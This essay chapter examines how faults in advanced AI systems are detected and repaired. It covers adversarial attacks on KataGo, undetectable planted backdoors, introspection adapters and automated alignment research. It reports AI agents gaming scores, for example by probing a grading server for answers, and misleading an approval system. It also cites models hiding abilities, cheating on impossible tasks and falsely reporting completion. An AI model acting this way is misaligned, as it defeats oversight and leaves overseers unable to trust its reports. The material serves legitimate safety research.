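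A model could also encode information in the wording of its reasoning, which is different from leaving it out. In another 2025 study, Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to work from paraphrased versions of its reasoning, and its performance did not fall, which suggests that the original wording did not carry hidden information. Training could change that. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor flags its reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that the monitor does not flag while continuing the same behaviour.

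### Training models to describe themselves

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed introspection adapters, small sets of extra weights that get a model to describe habits it picked up in training. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a Llama model, each to have a known behaviour. One copy introduced errors when asked to fix spelling, and another downplayed fire risks. The researchers then trained a single adapter so that any copy with it attached would describe its own behaviour when asked. After that, they attached the adapter to models it had not been trained on.

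The main test used 56 models that other researchers had given hidden behaviours and trained not to admit them. An AI investigator could question each model and make ten guesses about its behaviour. With the adapter, one of the guesses was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the next-best tool and 44 per cent for the best existing tool that reads a model's internals. The adapter also gave some signal on two models hiding their abilities, which ten earlier methods had failed to identify reliably. It reported such hiding in 33 per cent of responses from those two models, but also in 16 per cent of responses from similar models that were not hiding their abilities.

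The adapter's main weakness is that it tends to make a model report one of the behaviours the adapter learned to describe, even when the model has none of them. The adapter can also find behaviours but miss their cause. One test model had learned dozens of habits that exploit the flaws of a reward model. With the adapter, it reported 16 of 52 such habits, compared with 2 without it, but its reports never mentioned trying to get a high score.

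Again, the researchers knew the right answers because they or others had implanted the behaviours. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that the adapter is normally trained on models that come with a written description of how their behaviour changed. No such description exists for a harmful habit that nobody has thought of. The adapter sometimes describes behaviours unlike those in its training, so it isn't limited to a fixed list, but nobody knows how many it misses. Researchers have also proved that inspection cannot find certain planted faults, so a clean result does not show that a model is sound.

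An adapter might reveal that the hospital's system favours one manufacturer's drugs or recommends whatever the patient seems to want. These are general habits, which the model may represent in a form it can put into words. The adapter was not designed to find a single wrong belief about how a gene affects the risk of relapse.

### Calibration and honest mistakes

A system that is honestly mistaken can at best report that it is unsure. Its confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that answers given with 80 per cent confidence are correct 80 per cent of the time. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) found that models could assess whether their own answers were true and predict whether they would answer a question correctly.

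Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. Suppose two systems each make 1,000 recommendations and get 200 wrong. One gives 80 per cent confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the errors. The other gives 95 per cent confidence to 700 recommendations, of which 665 are right, and 45 per cent to the other 300, of which 135 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, and an oncologist who reviewed only those 300 would see 165 of the 200 errors.

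Confidence of this kind helps most when the system has some sign that a case is difficult, such as an unusual tumour or conflicting test results. But training a system on people's approval can distort the confidence it states, so it may state 95 per cent when its internal calculation supports 60. A probe could in principle reveal the difference, subject to the problems described above.

Measuring calibration requires knowing which answers were right. The hospital knows this for the 700 recommendations it can score, but not for the other 300. Canavan and colleagues' results suggest that confidence that is reliable on the first group may not be reliable on the second. The researchers mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would have been confident about the maths and unsure about the opinions. All the methods that worked without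 labels for these tasks were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths, even when they were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Testing them only on maths would not have revealed this problem. The researchers used an older Llama model that could not reason before answering, and they acknowledge that the mixture was unrealistic.

More capable systems should make fewer honest mistakes. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system's best guesses are always correct, so its honest answers are also true. One condition is that the system has enough information to work out the answer. It might lack that information if the laboratories that supplied its training records had all made the same error in measuring one gene. The system could then be 95 per cent confident in its mistaken advice against chemotherapy and report that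 confidence honestly, and a probe would find nothing inside it that contradicted the advice.

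## Repairing a fault and knowing that it is repaired

An honest mistake can still be discovered in other ways, for instance when a pharmacist notices that the hospital's system keeps recommending tamoxifen for patients who take paroxetine. In an ordinary program, a programmer could find the list of drug interactions and add the missing pair. A learned system has no such list, so its developers have to change its behaviour without seeing exactly where the mistake is, and then find out whether the change worked.

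### Why there is no line to correct

A learned system's handling of one drug depends on a great many weights, and each of those weights also affects other answers. A tiny example shows what happens when developers adjust them. Suppose the system calculates a risk by multiplying two activations by two weights and adding the results. For one patient the activations are 1 and 2, and the calculated risk is too low by 1. The smallest change that corrects it adds 0.2 to the first weight and 0.4 to the second, because

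1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1

For a second patient, whose activations are 2 and 1, the same change raises the risk estimate by 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.4 = 0.8, even if the estimate was right before. For a third, with activations of 2 and −1, the estimate stays the same.

A correction therefore spreads to other cases in proportion to how similarly the system represents them. This is useful if the second patient also takes paroxetine and the system had made the same mistake about her, but it does harm if she takes something else that the system represents similarly. Because the system has billions of weights, nobody can list in advance all the cases that a change will affect.

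### Four ways to change a learned system

The most common repair is further training. Developers show the system a few hundred corrected cases and adjust its weights until it gets them right. Afterwards, the system may still miss the interaction with tamoxifen when a record uses a brand name for paroxetine, or when the patient takes fluoxetine, which interferes with tamoxifen in the same way. It may also overgeneralize and stop recommending tamoxifen to patients on any antidepressant. Training on a narrow set of cases can weaken unrelated abilities too, so developers usually mix in ordinary cases.

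Developers can also look for the weights or activations most closely connected with the mistake and edit only those. This needs few examples, but the edit still affects similar cases, and the system may reach the same wrong answer through other weights or activations.

A filter is a separate piece of ordinary code that doesn't change the weights. It might, for example, block any plan that combines tamoxifen with paroxetine. People can read it and test it thoroughly, and it can't affect plans it doesn't block. But the fault remains in the system, and the filter stops only the cases its author thought of. It may also block good plans, such as one for a patient who has stopped taking paroxetine but still has it in her records.

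The last option is to roll back to an earlier version. This works only if somebody kept that version and any software it needs, and if the fault was not already in it. A hospital that rents its system depends on the developer to have kept them. If the fault came from laboratory records used to train every version, every earlier version will have it too. A rollback also discards later improvements, including repairs to other faults.

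### The fault in KataGo

The best-documented attempts to repair a system more capable than any person involve programs that play the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones, and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, learned mainly by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022).

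The researchers' first attacker got KataGo, a Go program, to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked mainly when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers added a filter that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. KataGo was only slightly weaker with the filter, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unfiltered version.

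They then trained a new attacker against the filtered version, and it exposed a much more serious fault. The attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group of the attacker's stones, then captured the ring. KataGo misjudged these circular groups so badly that it typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often the estimate fell sharply only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97 per cent of games against the unfiltered KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, a setting at which it is far stronger than the best human players. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the attacker won 72 per cent of 50 games.

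The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to human amateurs. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the fault before.

People could understand the attack once they had seen it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied records of the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Others have since used the same attack to beat several other leading programs.

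A weaker system can therefore find an error in a much stronger one. The attacker could do this here because every game has a definite winner, so it could learn from its results without anyone judging KataGo's moves. A program that searched for bad treatment plans would need an equally reliable way to recognise them, which the hospital has for only some of its recommendations.

The experiment also shows a risk in rolling back to an earlier version. An attack trained on KataGo's final version worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on an even earlier one. An attack developed against that earliest version did not work well on the two later ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that different versions have their own weaknesses, so going back far enough to escape one fault may bring back another.

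### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions with circular groups. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further. It used a slightly different circular attack and won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version, which now examined 4,096 positions per move.

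In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs. The first was KataGo's extra training, which had continued with more positions. The second was nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a way to win and KataGo then trained against that attacker. The third was a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They chose it because KataGo's developer had suggested that the fault came from a type of network that builds up its assessment of the board from small neighbourhoods. New or retrained attackers beat all three.

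| Repair | Attacker | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra training, to December 2023 | Retrained circular attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training, to December 2023 | New attack without circular groups | 512 | 91% |
| Extra training, to May 2024 | Retrained circular attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
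| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained circular attack | 512 | 81% |
| Different internal design | Retrained circular attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the new attack without circular groups, KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for no benefit. The other attacks all exploited the original fault. They varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, but people find these variations about equally easy to defend against. It is also easy to tell a beginner how to do it. KataGo can't take in an explanation, only examples, and what it learned from one kind of ring did not carry over reliably to the next. (Developers can at least give a language model a written rule, though they still have to check that it follows the rule.)

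Each repair did make the known attacks much less successful, and more searching usually helped the defender. The separately trained attacker won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to find the attacks, which in the nine-round version was 18 times the amount used to defend against them. Their tests date from 2024 and don't cover later versions of KataGo.

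Nobody has established the cause of the fault either. Wang and colleagues found a few internal values that changed sharply when a single stone completed a ring, and the extra training had altered the same values. This is a promising lead for editing the values, but it doesn't explain why KataGo learned to misjudge rings. The vision transformer's losses ruled out one suggested cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits a mistake they share.

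A fault like this would do less damage in a hospital than in a Go match against a determined opponent, because patients don't spend months learning to exploit a treatment adviser's faults. It would also be harder to notice without a lost game to reveal it.

### What a passed test shows

The version of KataGo that won all 50 games in May 2023 had passed the test that revealed its fault. Fifty games are a small sample. An attacker with a 6 per cent chance of winning each game would lose all 50 about one time in 22, since

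0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 4.5 per cent

But even a million wins against the same attacker would not have shown how KataGo would do against the retrained version, which soon won nearly half its games.

A repaired system may pass a test because the repair changed whatever caused the mistake, or because it taught the system to handle only the cases in the test. If developers used those cases, or others very like them, to make the repair, passing doesn't show which happened. To find out, they need to try cases that differ from the test in ways that shouldn't matter.

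In the tamoxifen example, the developers could keep back some of the paroxetine cases and test the repaired system on those, to see whether it had merely memorised the corrected patients. To check whether it had learned about the interaction, they would also need cases with brand names, with fluoxetine, and with paroxetine mentioned only in a letter from another clinic. They should include patients on antidepressants that hardly affect tamoxifen, in case the system now refuses tamoxifen too often. They would also need to repeat the tests it passed before the repair, to see what else had changed.

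All these tests require someone who knows the right answers and can think of the relevant variations. A pharmacist can do both for a known drug interaction. But if the machine gives the wrong weight to an unfamiliar gene, people may not know which patients count as similar, and then they can't tell whether the new cases test the same fault.

A new search for failures, by people or programs that played no part in the repair, can help find variations of the fault that the developers missed, but it can't prove that none remain. Tseng and colleagues use a more realistic measure of success, the amount of computation needed to train an attacker that beats the repaired program. A failed search therefore shows only that finding a remaining fault would take more effort than was spent looking for it.

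A new setting, like a new attacker, can expose faults that seemed to be repaired. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to have Claude run an office vending machine. In the first trial Claude lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. Months later, Anthropic tried again with better models, better tools and a second AI agent as chief executive. The business did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This was not a controlled experiment, and the journalists may have tried harder than Anthropic's employees to get things for free. Even so, the system's success in Anthropic's offices was a poor guide to how it would perform elsewhere.

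### Planted faults

KataGo's fault was an accident, but someone who trains a system could also plant a fault deliberately, so that the system behaves normally except on inputs that only they know how to produce. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to build a system for approving loans. The bank can measure the system's accuracy on a sample of past applications, but the sample will almost certainly contain none of the rare inputs that trigger a planted fault.

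The paper proves that better testing would not always help, because no efficient test can tell a system with certain planted faults from one trained honestly. An efficient test is one whose running time stays manageable as the system grows. If the examiner can only ask the system questions, somebody could hide such a fault in any model. If the examiner can also read all the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple kinds of learned system, not today's language models.

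Both proofs rest on assumptions from cryptography that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve. Researchers widely believe these assumptions but have not proved them. The paper also proves that some planted faults survive further training, so a bank could not rely on a little extra training as a precaution.

Two years later, a team that included some of the same researchers showed that one can sometimes remove a fault without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The method extends the self-correction of programs, in which one asks a program random related questions instead of the original question and combines the answers.

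Suppose a planted fault affects one in a million typical inputs, and the method uses 20 random inputs to answer a question. The chance that any of them triggers the fault is at most one in 50,000. Whoever planted the fault can choose which question to corrupt, but can't control which inputs the method will use to answer it.

The method can combine the answers only if it's known how correct answers to different questions are related. The theorem therefore assumes that the ground truth is close to a simple mathematical form, such as a weighted sum of the inputs, a polynomial, or a rule that depends on only a few inputs. Whoever built the system need not be honest, but users must check that the system is accurate on typical inputs. The theorem then guarantees answers that are accurate on average and essentially the same as they would have been without the planted fault, although some may still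 be wrong.

Neither theorem settles the case of accidental errors. The 2022 result concerns faults that someone has hidden using cryptography. Nobody hides an accidental error, so ordinary tests may find it, as the attacker found KataGo's. But it might also be too rare or unfamiliar for anyone to find, and the theorem doesn't show how often this happens. The theorem also compares a faulty system with an honestly trained one. If honest training on flawed medical records produces an error about a gene, both systems will share it.

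The removal method could get rid of an accidental fault that affected few inputs, provided the correct answers had the required form. Treatment plans don't have that form, and a mistake that comes from the records would also appear in the answers the method treats as clean.

### Project Glasswing

In ordinary software, people can usually find the lines that cause a fault and rewrite them, but repair can still fall far behind detection. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to look for security faults in important software. Some of the faults the model found had gone unnoticed for decades. Anthropic describes a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, and a 16-year-old fault in the video software FFmpeg.

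Anthropic also uses its models to search for faults in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes the totals on a dashboard, which does not separate old faults from recent ones. The table compares the dashboard's November figures with the May figures reported in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and in Coopersmith's (2026) mailing-list message, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

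| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible faults found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The first row overstates the number of known faults. By November, outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the possible faults and confirmed 6,009, but had not checked the other 31,590. The reported faults are a fairer basis for comparison. Maintainers had repaired about 6 per cent of them by May and 12 per cent by November, while the number not known to be repaired rose from 1,499 to 4,458.

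In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of repairs. Most reports were still within the 90 days that the industry usually allows before publishing a fault, some repairs had probably gone uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The first reason no longer explained the May reports by November. Even if all 629 repairs had been to those 1,596 faults, about 60 per cent would still have had no known repair. (The true share may be lower, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates.)

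VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reaches a harsher conclusion, counting only 217 repairs, 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the totals differ because 217 is the number of faults marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes every reported fault for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report. VulnCheck sells data on security faults, so it has an interest in the argument, but repairs are far behind reports by either count.

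Some reports do not require a repair. VulnCheck says the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, confirmed six as minor faults and had yet to assess the other nine. The security firms' 94 per cent confirmation rate covers a different set of reports and includes real faults that maintainers may choose not to fix, so it doesn't contradict these figures.

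Organisations repair faults much faster when the code is their own. Anthropic reports that business customers used another of its models to repair more than 2,100 faults in three weeks. The backlog in open-source software therefore seems to come mostly from a shortage of people with the time and authority to check and release repairs. AI agents can also propose repairs, but somebody still has to decide whether to accept them.

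A repair may also fail to reach the people who need it. According to the dashboard, users may not have installed the new versions. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, discusses security repairs that developers have made in a project's main code but not in a version they have released. The main code would then pass a test for the fault, but the released version would still have it.

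## Relying on advanced systems to fix other advanced systems

People have yet to deal with many of the faults that AI has found in software. An obvious response is to have machines fix the faults too, including those in AI systems themselves. If it takes a system as capable as the hospital's adviser to notice that the adviser gives the wrong weight to a gene, such a system might also correct the weight and confirm that the correction worked. This is a leading proposal for keeping very advanced AI safe, and researchers have begun to test parts of it.

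### The argument and the people who make it

The argument has four premises:

1. People cannot find or repair some faults in advanced AI systems.
2. A sufficiently capable AI system can.
3. People can check that system's work more easily than they could do it themselves.
4. Once people have good reason to trust one generation of systems, it can establish whether the next generation deserves trust.

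If all four are true, people only have to make the first generation trustworthy by their own efforts.

Leike gave an early version of this idea in 2022, in the same essay that argued that checking is easier than doing. He thought people could aim to build a system aligned and capable enough to make faster progress on alignment than they can, a more modest goal than working out how to align arbitrarily capable systems.

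In July 2023 OpenAI adopted this plan under the name superalignment, with Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, in charge. They wanted to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses experiments on making AI systems behave as intended. Many copies of it would then work on aligning far more capable systems. OpenAI promised the project a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, but disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had left. Leike continued this work at Anthropic.

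Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) argues for using AI models in alignment research, partly because models already help build their successors and alignment research may fall behind unless models speed it up too. Anthropic does not think its current models are general-purpose alignment scientists, and it says human oversight is still essential.

Two essays from 2025 set out conditions for this plan to work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that developers must be able to evaluate the research, prevent the systems from sabotaging it or holding back, and give it enough time and resources. He suggests starting with experiments, whose results are easier to evaluate, and using them to get better at evaluating the rest. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, Joshua Clymer wants human safety researchers to aim to replace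 themselves with AI agents that are at least as capable and trustworthy. The agents would have to try as hard on tasks that people can't check as on tasks that they can. Good results on checkable tasks don't show that they would, just as the hospital's 700 scored recommendations don't show whether the other 300 are right.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

People who supervise a system more capable than themselves are like a weak teacher with a strong student. Researchers can imitate this situation by training a stronger AI model using only a weaker model's judgements and seeing how good it becomes. OpenAI researchers introduced this method, called weak-to-strong supervision, in 2023.

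The student can end up better than its teacher because it already has many abilities from earlier training, and the teacher's labels mostly show it which ones to use. Suppose the teacher compares 1,000 pairs of chatbot replies and picks the worse reply in 300 of them, at random. No simple rule reproduces those 300 mistakes, so the student will more easily learn the rule behind the other 700 choices. But if the teacher always picks the longer reply, the student may learn that simple rule instead. It would then reproduce the teacher's mistakes, just as the human simulator in the guarded vault learned to reproduce people's mistakes.

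Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time, and the student reaches 75 per cent with the teacher's labels but would reach 80 with correct ones, the student has recovered 15/20 = 0.75 of the gap. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's labels worked as well as correct ones. Somebody must know the correct answers to calculate the score, but not to use a method once it exists.

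### Nine agents and one score

The problem is suitable for automation because attempts at it can be scored. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues (April 2026), describes an experiment that gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion weights, the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion, and the task was to say which of two chatbot replies was better. Each agent had its own workspace and could share findings and code with the others. A separate server held the correct answers and returned only a score. The researchers gave each agent a vague starting direction, such as changing how much each training example counts, and otherwise left it alone.

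Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which recovered 0.23 of the gap. After five more days and a total of 800 hours of work, the agents had recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. In another run, the agents had no separate starting directions. They soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though according to Anthropic they still recovered almost three times as much as the two researchers.

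One of the agents' methods, which recovered 0.78 of the gap, puts each question to the strong model in several wordings and checks how consistent the answers are. It uses this consistency and the teacher's confidence to estimate how likely the teacher is to be wrong on that question. It then replaces the teacher's label with a combination of the two models' answers, which mostly follows the strong model when the teacher seems unreliable. The method can therefore bring out what the strong model has already learned, but it may reinforce the strong model's mistakes if that model is consistently wrong.

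The score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the best method would do on new questions. The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and keep whatever scored highest, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. The methods' results on other tasks are a better guide. For those tasks, the researchers allowed adjustments to the settings but not to the methods themselves. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in recognising correct solutions to maths problems. In recognising correct code, it recovered 0.47, about double the human score. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code.

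Wen and colleagues also used Anthropic's production systems to try the 0.78 method, which Anthropic's announcement describes as the agents' most effective, on Claude Sonnet 4. The improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. They found that Sonnet's own preferences between replies were too weak to correct many labels, and suspect this was because they asked for those preferences in too simple a way. They tried only one method, so this is weak evidence that the approach fails on larger models, but there is no evidence yet that it works on them.

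The agents also tried to game the score in ways the researchers had not predicted. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some agents extracted correct answers from the server by changing only one answer and seeing whether the score went up or down. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, but when they closed one loophole the agents found others. Some of these tricks also worked on the separate sets of harder questions that the researchers had kept for testing, so a good score on those questions did not prove that a method was genuine.

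### Ten known failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is a step towards repairing AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents try to repair ten known failures, including agreeing with users' false beliefs, lying under pressure, and making claims that a source does not support. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model. Each repair was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

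Each repair had to do well on three to five public tests. The researchers calculated what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the repair closed on each test, then took the geometric mean of those fractions. If a repair closes 0.4 of the gap on two tests and none on a third, the ordinary average is 0.27, but the geometric mean is 0. A repair therefore could not score well by fixing one form of a failure and ignoring the others. The researchers also rejected repairs that clearly weakened the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

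The researchers kept one test for each failure secret from the agents. On all ten of these tests, the repair with the best public score improved on the unrepaired model. Repairs also improved behaviour in almost all conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the failure, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents could optimise only one public test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Similarly, KataGo learned to resist the attacks it had trained on but not variations of them.

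Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed repairs for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best repair beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' best score was partly due to luck because it was the highest of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is not direct. They suggest that people choose how to measure a failure, let agents search for repairs, and then refine the most promising ones.

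A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same repair, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it had built training data that imitated a test, and in eight it had tried to mislead the system that approved its plans, with some attempts falling into more than one group. None of the cheating attempts produced the repair that the researchers reported for a failure. However, the true rate may be higher, because the agents and the model that confirmed suspected cases were all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor could share the agents' blind spots.

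In all of these tests a strong system repaired much weaker ones. Chen and colleagues also had a weaker system try to repair a stronger one, which is closer to what the argument requires. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet. In about 60 hours Sonnet tested more than 50 datasets, and the best raised the early version's score in an automated audit to 65 per cent. The released version of Opus, which had gone through Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent.

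This is the best evidence so far that one generation of models can help repair the next. But Sonnet was optimising the same kind of audit that measured its success, and the early version of Opus had already received some alignment training. The two models differed little in ability, and people had already identified and measured all ten failures.

### Why errors could survive review

The strongest objection to the plan holds even if the agents sabotage nothing. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that honest agents could still produce research that looks convincing but is badly wrong, leading people to deploy a dangerous system they believe is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and their colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped invent debate as a safety method.

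Such a programme would aim to make an overall estimate of how likely it is that the next system is secretly pursuing its own goals. Some of the work, such as writing code for an experiment, has clear success criteria. Other tasks lack clear criteria but are still easy for people to judge well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. An example is deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about how a far more capable system would behave in the real world. Developers can't check this directly, because they can't safely put the system in a position to cause a disaster and see what it does.

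If people train agents on their own flawed judgements of such work, the agents' mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers accept, as in the example of the 100 answers. Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find, partly because some will be unlike any that people make. For instance, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. Agents will also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and eventually some of it may rest on arguments that nobody can follow.

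Other sciences recover from mistakes because later experiments expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea after experiments contradicted it and a better theory replaced it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes this way, because people might deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

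The paper makes an argument and does not measure how often such errors happen. It mentions that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing such a task 29 per cent of the time. But people caught those errors, so the figures don't show how many others went undetected. The claim that alignment research gets no feedback from the world also seems too strong, because developers see small failures in the systems they release. These are useful if serious failures would have the same causes, but nobody knows whether they would, and work on that question is also hard to supervise.

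### Ten findings

Even if every piece of research is sound, people or agents could combine the pieces wrongly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each provide evidence that the next system is safe. Suppose that the odds are even at first, and that each finding alone would double the odds in favour of safety. If the findings are independent, the odds become

2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1

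and the chance that the system is unsafe is about 0.1 per cent. But suppose that all ten rest on the same assumption, such as that a particular probe detects dishonesty, so closely that they would all come out the same way. Then the other nine add nothing to the first. The odds are only 2 to 1, and the chance that the system is unsafe is one in three.

Real cases would fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the probe doesn't work, in which case all ten findings are worthless and the odds are still even. If it does work, the findings are independent. Assuming that the findings don't change anyone's view of the probe, the chance that the system is unsafe is

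0.9 × 1/1,025 + 0.1 × 1/2 ≈ 5 per cent

This is about fifty times the figure for independent findings. Almost all of it comes from doubt about the probe, so another hundred findings of the same kind would hardly reduce it. One good test of the probe could reduce it more than all of those findings.

People can easily spot some shared assumptions, such as when two papers use the same probe, but a bias that all the agents picked up in training is harder to see. An agent could select a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust its selection.

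### Ten handovers

As in a chain of overseers, each generation must also hand over safely to the next. If ten handovers are independent and each succeeds 98 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten succeed is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82 per cent

Each handover would have to be about 99.9 per cent reliable for ten in a row to have a 99 per cent chance of succeeding. Reliability may also fall as systems become more capable and their work becomes harder to judge. If it dropped by one percentage point each time, from 98 per cent at the first handover to 89 per cent at the tenth, the chance that all ten succeed would be about 51 per cent.

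Correlation has a different effect on handovers. If each of the ten handovers has a 98 per cent chance of success, and only a hidden flaw shared by all of them can make any of them fail, then all ten succeed 98 per cent of the time. But developers could get that 98 per cent figure only from assessments like the one with ten findings, so correlated evidence might lead them to overestimate it.

### Keeping to measurable tasks

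One answer is to automate only the research that people can score. Chen and colleagues point out that in their experiment they judged each repair by tests chosen in advance, rather than by someone's general impression. This is a good reason to use agents on known failures, where they already seem to help. Doing so would also give human researchers more time for vaguer problems.

But it leaves out failures that nobody has learned to measure, which the argument for machine repair most needs to cover. If a failure is new, or has always been too minor to measure, the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues also expect some serious failures to appear only after a system has worked for days, which would make each repair attempt much slower. Alignment might then fall behind the systems' other abilities, which are easier to test. Somebody also still has to decide whether the tests measure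 what matters.

Even ordinary abilities are becoming harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, report this for the skills that models need for AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

### Better generalisation and better oversight

Another answer is to train agents on tasks people can judge and rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they can't. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will then design good new ones. The two tasks have a lot in common, so this might work. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict a flawed measure. And if people can't judge the new tests it designs, they can't tell whether the skill carried over.

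Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong supervision could help. If agents found a method that worked in many subjects, developers could use it to train agents to judge fuzzier work, with people as the weak teachers. This hope is reasonable, but the best method's score fell from 0.94 on maths to 0.47 on code. Researchers could see the fall only because they knew the correct answers, and they would have no such score on a fuzzy task.

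Better oversight could in principle give the agents a more accurate training signal. Most oversight methods, including debate, break a hard question into smaller, easier ones. According to Bowkis and colleagues, some of the smaller questions in a safety assessment, such as how relevant an experiment is, would still call for judgement. That might be acceptable if people judge the smaller questions more accurately than the big one, but nobody has established whether they do. The methods also have no good way to combine the answers when the doubts about them are correlated, as in the example of the ten findings.

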